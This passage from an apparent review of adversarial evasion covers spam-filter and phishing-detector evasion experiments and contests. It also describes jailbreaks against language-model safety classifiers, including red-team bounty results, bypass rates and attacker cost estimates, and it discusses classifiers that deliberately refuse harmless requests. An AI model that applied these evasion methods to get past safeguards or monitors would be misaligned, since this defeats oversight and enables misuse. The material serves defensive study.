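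A lucky delivery also misled participants, who probably then built on a message that would normally fail. The odds of the next attempt being blocked were more than 20 times as high right after a reversal, and each reversal raised the odds of failure on later attempts by about half. The noise made it harder for participants to learn how the filter worked, whereas the rational spammer in models of randomised filters already knows the probabilities and allows for them.

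Reversing 10% of the filter's decisions lowers its accuracy on ordinary mail from 91% to about 83%, a bigger loss than the five points gained against the participants. Ke and colleagues recommend a small amount of noise, but warn that the defender must weigh the protection against the lost accuracy.

### How the edits differed from an optimal attack

The attacker in Lowd and Meek's model looks for the message that gets past the filter with the fewest changes. Ke and colleagues compared groups of participants with one another, not with this optimum, but several of the participants' habits are hard to reconcile with it.

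Participants got better at passing the filter, but the scores of their delivered messages hardly improved. They learned what would get through, but not how to do it with fewer changes. One reason may be that they made nearly 48 word edits per attempt, so they could not easily tell which edits mattered. Lowd and Meek's algorithm makes one edit at a time.

Participants also used only some of the available disguises. Synonyms made up less than 3% of edits, while substitutions of one or two characters made up more than 45%. Some of these substitutions replaced one word with another that happened to look similar, since many short words differ by only a character or two. But more than 22% of the two-character substitutions produced strings that are not in the dictionary, so many were probably deliberate misspellings. Dalvi and colleagues' scenario, in which spammers replace words with synonyms,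 therefore seems a poor description of what people do unprompted.

Participants also spent more time on the next attempt after their score improved, and less after several blocked messages in a row. An optimising attacker would have the most reason to put in effort when nothing had worked yet.

The filter was harder to evade when it used a larger share of the words in the original email. In the tasks with noise, an increase of ten percentage points in this share roughly doubled the odds that the filter would block an attempt. This agrees with Li and Vorobeychik's simulations of spammers who substitute words. However, there were only ten emails, and they may have differed in other ways that affected the result.

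Professional spammers have more practice than these participants and more to gain than a few dollars. The experiment shows how people search under a given penalty for changing a message, but it can't show how much real spammers mind making changes, because the scoring formula set the penalty.

### A model fitted to the participants

Ke and colleagues then built a model that predicts the next attempt instead of calculating the best one. For each word the filter used, a support vector machine took the two previous attempts, the feedback and the participant's demographics, and predicted whether the participant would add or remove the word. Other models predicted whether the participant would replace a deleted word.

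The predictions were more than 97% accurate on average, but most of the 500 words stay the same from one attempt to the next, so a model that always predicted no change would also be right most of the time. A better test is whether simulated participants get the same results as real ones. The scores below are rescaled to run from 10 to 100 for each email.

| Filter and scoring | Participants' average score | Model's average score |
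|---|---|---|
| No noise, all changes count | 24.0 | 28.6 |
| No noise, substitutions free | 30.1 | 31.6 |
| Noise, all changes count | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| Noise, substitutions free | 20.6 | 21.1 |

The model reproduces the effect of noise and the small benefit of free substitutions when noise is present. It overestimates how well people do against a plain filter when all changes count.

Ke and colleagues proposed using the model to design better filters, but did not train a filter against it. Li and Vorobeychik's retraining method could do this by adding the model's predicted disguises to the training data instead of the optimal ones. Whether the resulting filter would stop more real spam is an open question, and it might be weak against the few spammers who do optimise.

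### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied the work of actual criminals. A security company gave them access to the logs of its phishing detector, a set of image classifiers that examine logos, input forms and the general look of a page. The detector passes pages it cannot classify confidently to a human analyst.

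In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated or resembled the 40 most targeted websites, and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these pages, looking for any that might have been altered to evade detection. They stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 screenshots, so only about 2% of those they checked looked like evasion. The other pages had produced uncertain results for different reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from the training data.

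The researchers then coded the tactics on each of the 100 pages. Many pages used more than one.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

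Most of these tactics stop software from reading the company's name, as spammers did when they covered pictures of text with noise. None of them requires knowledge of the detector's parameters. They are also very different from the small changes that image classifiers are trained to resist, because these attackers accepted changes that a victim might notice. A page without a logo looks different from the original, and six pages had neither a logo nor a company name.

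Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers were unlikely to have computed gradients, but acknowledged that only the attackers could confirm this. A blurred logo, for example, could come from guesswork or from a program that tried many levels of blur.

The sample also excludes pages that the detector confidently accepted, which include the most successful attacks, and pages that it confidently blocked. The counts therefore describe attacks that partly worked, and they might miss more sophisticated attackers entirely.

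Public incident records don't fill this gap. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real, mostly from a public list kept by the non-profit MITRE. It discounts attacks that researchers staged without malice and those that would not have achieved a real attacker's goals.

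### What attackers can see, and what evasion costs

The participants in the email experiment got immediate feedback from a single filter. Real attackers often get much less feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops spam in four layers, which look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, suspicious patterns of activity and, finally, forbidden content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The same post may also get a different response another time, for reasons the spammer can't see. Most research on evasion includes only the last layer in its models.

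Even when attackers can test their work freely, the number of tests is a poor measure of what an attack costs. In a 2021 contest, teams had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, which reported a probability of phishing for every page submitted. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector:

| Place | Queries | Last submission |
|---|---|---|
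| First | 320 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 42 or earlier |

The contest ranked successful teams by their number of queries. The third-placed team was one person, who finished weeks before anyone else. The winners were two security researchers who used their detailed knowledge of web pages. They had considered using many queries to copy the detectors, but changed their plan when they saw how few the leaders had used. The fourth team apparently automated its attack, which probably took little human effort. An attacker who pays for labour but gets queries for free might therefore prefer the fourth team's method. The dates are only a rough guide to effort, since the winners first submitted on day 31 and nobody recorded how long they had worked before that.

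Expertise also decided a 2020 malware contest. The winning attackers hid each malicious program inside another program, and all 50 of their samples evaded every detector, including the winner of the defenders' half of the contest, which stopped 77% of all the malware submitted.

In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that finding an alteration that fools the classifier takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common trait. Without such variety, he expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours of their use on a large scale. In the games described earlier, the attacker incurs a penalty for each change to each message. In Berlin's account, most of the effort comes before the first message is sent, and it can be wasted if analysts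 notice a pattern.

### What practitioners report

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself, two involving poisoning and three evasion. The other reports were vague or concerned data breaches and ordinary security failures such as theft of computing power.

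Two of the three evasion reports were about self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third, the clearest case of evasion in the survey, was about job seekers who sent large numbers of applications to find out what worked. Another respondent, answering a different question, had seen users test comments to learn what triggered spam and abuse filters, and then share their findings. Lowd and Meek analysed this kind of probing, but these users did it together and by hand.

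The survey can show that such attacks occur but not how often, because its figures depend on what respondents noticed, remembered and regarded as an attack. Successful evasion may leave no trace, and fewer than a third of the respondents said they knew much about attacks on machine learning. The survey also covered many industries where nobody has much reason to evade a classifier.

Respondents probably know more about who can use their systems. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), 271 practitioners each described one AI project. Outsiders could see the model and submit inputs to it in 4.1% of cases, which is what white-box evasion usually requires. In another 34.6%, they could submit inputs but could not see the model. The training data were public in 6.6% of cases. The number of inputs that outsiders could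 submit varied widely:

| Inputs allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues compared these query limits with the number of queries that eleven published black-box attacks required. Eight required between 100 and 1,000, a range that was among the rarest limits in practice. Most systems that accept queries allow either very few or an unlimited number.

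The averages are a poor guide to spam filters, which have to accept mail from strangers. They also cover only the access that practitioners know about, so they may leave out spammers who test messages on their own accounts.

A more recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little about attacks because its questions to 12 professionals were mainly about their concerns and training. Those with a background in security education were more worried about attacks on machine learning, but this result is tentative because the sample was so small.

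### Attackers with AI tools

All the observations of attackers so far date from 2022 or earlier. Ke and colleagues assumed in 2016 that evasion was largely manual, and knew of no general-purpose tool that could automate it. AI agents can now edit a page, submit it, read the result and try again without human help, so that assumption is out of date.

It is less clear how far real attackers have adopted such methods against classifiers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim and adds no new evidence.

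Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might use fuzzing, which means trying many random variations and keeping whichever works best. The strategy is much the same as searching with gradients, but it chooses candidates less efficiently. The tactics on phishing pages would look the same whether a person or a program chose them, so counting tactics cannot reveal a switch to automated search. Logs of repeated submissions would be more informative, because a search program tends to submit a series of small variations.

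Automation would remove several human weaknesses that helped the filter in the email experiment. Software does not stop after repeated refusals unless it is programmed to, and it can change one word at a time. It can also reduce the effect of noise by repeating queries. If a filter reverses each decision independently with a probability of 10%, an attacker who submits the same message three times and goes by the majority will be misled only 2.8% of the time. Defences that work because people get confused or discouraged may therefore fail against automated attackers, which are closer to the rational players of game theory.

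AI tools do not by themselves give attackers more access to a detector. Without feedback from the detector, a program cannot optimise against it directly, though it can still be tuned on a substitute. AI should therefore have the greatest effect on systems that allow unlimited queries.

### Turning observations into costs and priors

Observing attackers could help set the costs that Brückner and colleagues could not estimate from past mail, but each kind of data informs a different part of the model.

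The contest gives a rough idea of the cost of developing an attack. Suppose one person takes 12 days to evade a detector and a day's work is worth $300. The attack then costs $3,600 to develop, or 36 cents per page if the attacker uses it on 10,000 pages. If analysts learn to block it after 100 pages, the cost is $36 per page. The attacker's cost function should therefore include the speed of the defender's response. If an AI tool could do the same work for $100, the attack would cost $1 per page even if analysts blocked it after 100 pages, and many more targets would be worth attacking.

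The payoffs in a game also depend on whether the defender is the company that made the detector or the customer who uses it. In an example from Apruzzese and colleagues, malware gets past a detector and the customer pays a ransom. The attacker gains what the customer loses, but the company may lose almost nothing if its contract excludes liability.

The email experiment's most useful output for adversarial risk analysis is its record of each original message with all its altered versions. A defender could model one type of spammer from these records, model another as an optimiser, and assign a probability to each type. Evidence of automated probing would be a reason to raise the probability of the second type.

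A defender could use the phishing counts to set a prior over tactics, but only after correcting for how the pages were selected. Blurred logos appeared on 23 pages and masking on 3. Suppose the detector gives uncertain scores to half of all pages with blurred logos but only 5% of those with masking, and blocks the rest with high confidence. The counts would then imply about 46 pages with blurred logos and 60 with masking, so masking would be the more common tactic. The defender can estimate these rates by applying each tactic to known phishing pages and recording how often the detector's score is uncertain.

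## Classifiers that screen requests to language models

Companies that run AI chatbots face attackers who want an answer from the system they are trying to fool. Developers train language models to refuse requests such as how to make a nerve agent, and the models usually do. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets the model to answer anyway. To catch jailbreaks, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs separate classifiers that screen requests and replies and block any that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the figures on how well these classifiers work come from Anthropic's own tests.

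### Training data from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version. It starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that announced the system, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers turn the rules into training data as follows:

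1. A language model without training in refusing harmful requests writes requests in every category, and then writes replies to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones.

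The researchers add harmless requests collected from contractors and train one classifier on requests and another on replies. Steps 3 and 4 simulate the attacker. In Arce and colleagues' terms, they form a random channel that turns a plain request into many disguised ones, but nobody set its probabilities to match what real attackers do.

The reply classifier has to work while the model is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates whether the whole reply will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Because users have already seen the earlier text, the later stages of training use the highest estimate so far:

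P(harmful | first t tokens) = max over s ≤ t of σ(zₛ),

where zₛ is the raw score at token s and σ converts scores to probabilities.

### What counts as a successful attack

A spam filter fails whenever it delivers spam, but a reply that gets past these classifiers may be too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that the most worrying attacker has only basic scientific training and needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Testers therefore look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. A language model grades each reply against a list of details that commonly appear in an unrestricted model's answers. The reply counts as a success for the attacker if it scores at least half as much as an unrestricted answer.

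A simplified version of a calculation by Sharma and colleagues shows why universal jailbreaks matter. If an attacker needs detailed answers to ten questions and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the attacker gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes this independence, because the same jailbreak works on every question.

### Paid testers instead of a model

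Anthropic's main evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. They had ten questions, a description of the system and a possible reward of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the usual detail. However, the prototype was far too strict to use, because it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

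In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who passed the first question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak.

The four participants who succeeded took 50 hours each on average, and none took less than 33. But all the participants together spent more than 900 hours for each person who succeeded. An attacker who doesn't know whether they have the necessary skill should expect to need closer to 900 hours than 50.

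The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants could learn from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the recipe. It was also easier because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. However, paid testers may be weaker than the best attackers, and they had little reason to improve an answer once it earned the prize. Red-teaming can prove that a defence is vulnerable but not that it is safe, as is also true of attacks on image classifiers.

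It also provides a rough price for an attack, which most of the formal models require and few defenders can estimate. Anthropic calculates that its maximum reward at the time, $26,000, came to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find. The company watches for black markets in jailbreaks because testers might sell their discoveries to anyone who offered more.

### From the first version to its successor

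After the prototype, Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version that covered chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The rate without classifiers depends heavily on how researchers choose the attacks, and this set included only attacks that worked on an unrestricted model. In a sample of prompts from the human testers, the rate without classifiers was just 14%, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of the questions to get them through. The prototype's classifiers cut that rate to 0.5%.

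The practical version refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000 (about 19), an increase that was not statistically significant. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. In the table, a serious bypass is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the usual detail. The amount of computation is relative to the first design.

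| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious bypasses | Refusals in ordinary use | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The second design checks each reply together with the request, because a reply can look harmless on its own. The two-stage design saves money by checking everything with a small classifier and sending only the roughly 10% that look suspicious to a larger one.

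The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the language model produces anyway as it writes. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. It passes 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

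The two tend to make different mistakes, so an attacker has to find wording that fools both.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but even a harmful reply may begin harmlessly, so treating every token equally would train the probe to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each point in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score and τ is a constant. The loss then depends mostly on the passages with the highest averaged scores.

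The last design had the lowest rate of serious bypasses, but testers found only one, so the rate is uncertain. If this design were no harder to bypass than the first, testers would have found about four serious bypasses on average in 198,000 attempts, and at most one about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together provide better evidence of improvement, with 8 serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design. The tests also differed in their rewards, some of their questions and the language model that the classifiers protected.

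Testers in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for either two-stage design, but outside experts found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% to the computation and refuses 87% fewer requests than the old design (0.05% rather than 0.38%). The 87% figure overstates the improvement, because the version of the old design that Cunningham and colleagues built themselves refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the fall about 32%.

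Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses two stages. Its first stage is a fast classifier that detects whether content concerns biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for likely jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues give no figures on how well OpenAI's system resists attack.

### Who pays for caution

In the spam experiments, blocking a good message was the worse error, so the filter blocked a message only when the probability that it was spam exceeded a threshold above 50%. With language models, answering a harmful request is the worse error. If it is R times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the classifier should block a request whenever the probability that it is harmful exceeds 1/(1 + R), which is 1% if R is 99. In July 2026, Anthropic described a "safety margin" of this kind in its classifiers for cyberattacks. Anthropic deliberately has them block some harmless requests,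 and it made the margin larger for its model Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

As with the lender who sets a stricter standard, some honest people are refused. Average refusal rates can hide this, because most people never ask about anything close to a restricted subject. In one test, Anthropic retrained a classifier on new jailbreaks, and the share of advanced but harmless biology questions that it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic lets some users with a legitimate need bypass the classifiers after a manual check. These users avoid wrongful refusals, but attackers could try to pass the check or steal an approved user's credentials.

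### How the formal models fit

These attackers can change anything in a request, provided that the model can still interpret it and give a useful answer, so they are not limited to a small ball around the original. A worst-case defender therefore has no clear set of alterations to search or certify. Pierazzi and colleagues require that an altered file still do its job, which is closer to the constraint on these attackers.

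Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult multiple-choice science test on which guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32% with another. Dalvi and colleagues' cost function can represent this loss, just as it represents the loss when altered spam no longer sells the product.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that persistent attackers continuously test the company's safeguards. Lowd and Meek's framework describes how attackers can learn from such tests, but their theorems cover only linear filters. Stackelberg models leave out this learning because they assume that the attacker already knows the classifier.

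The defender can also learn from past attacks. Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from testers by date, generated variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, though deployment could take days. The result is weaker evidence of how the new classifier would perform against attackers who adapt to it, because the testers wrote the later prompts against the old one.

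Games with a fixed classifier cannot represent this cycle. The repeated rounds of Dalvi and colleagues and the games in which the attacker moves first represent it better, but neither predicts how often a working jailbreak will be publicly available. Anthropic expected one to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each repair takes two days, a new public jailbreak could appear every 10 to 20 days without exceeding that rate. An attacker who needs weeks of help would then be interrupted repeatedly.

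Retraining does not fix every weakness. Anthropic reports that it redesigned its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak found by government testers, instead of just blocking that method. A jailbreak can also have consequences far beyond one bad answer. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for 19 days and added a classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use that method. The payoffs in most games cover only individual messages, so they would leave out losses such as this suspension.

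Developers can raise the attacker's costs by closing accounts. The game of Dritsoula and colleagues can represent this because its attacker incurs a penalty when detected. Suppose a developer closes an account after every 100 attempts and a new one costs $10. The tester who found the serious bypass in the final design took 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at the testers' average pace. That many attempts would use up 34 accounts, which would cost $340, while 30 hours of skilled work at $520 an hour would cost $15,600. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $500, the accounts would cost $17,000, about as much as the work.

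### Explicit models of the attacker

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models a conversation as a game on a tree of possible moves. The defender can answer, refuse or redirect the user, and the attacker sees the response before choosing the next prompt. In equilibrium, both sides' choices must be optimal at every point in the conversation, including points they do not expect to reach. This model captures repeated attempts better than the one-shot spam games do. In one example, the defender loses 1 for a jailbreak and nothing for a refusal. With only these payoffs, the defender would do best to refuse everything, so a usable version also needs a penalty for refusing harmless requests.

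Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues model the attacker with a game or ARA. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report partly resembles ARA, in that it lists seven ways an attacker might get sustained help, such as finding a jailbreak, buying one or stealing the model, and judges how likely they are, mostly without numbers. An ARA defender would assign probability distributions to attackers' skill, patience and gains, and simulate how many would give up before succeeding. The distribution for skill could start from the public challenge, in which about 1% of those who passed the first question passed all eight.

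To estimate the attacker's gains, a defender could use Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak gives attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Because only the gain over existing tools counts, a jailbreak that revealed a famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score zero now that every scanner detects it. The utilities in the spam games leave out what the attacker could achieve by other means.

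Nearly all the models in earlier sections also judge each input separately, but an attacker can spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across requests. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the whole conversation after each reply. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones. That false-positive rate is 20 times the final design's refusal rate, so the method is better suited to choosing cases for review than to blocking replies.

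A classifier can also fail without being attacked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a setting meant for internal use that kept the biological-weapons classifiers from running on contractors' conversations for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting also switched off the logging, so Anthropic had to search the transcripts afterwards. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have gained access by getting a job with one of its suppliers.
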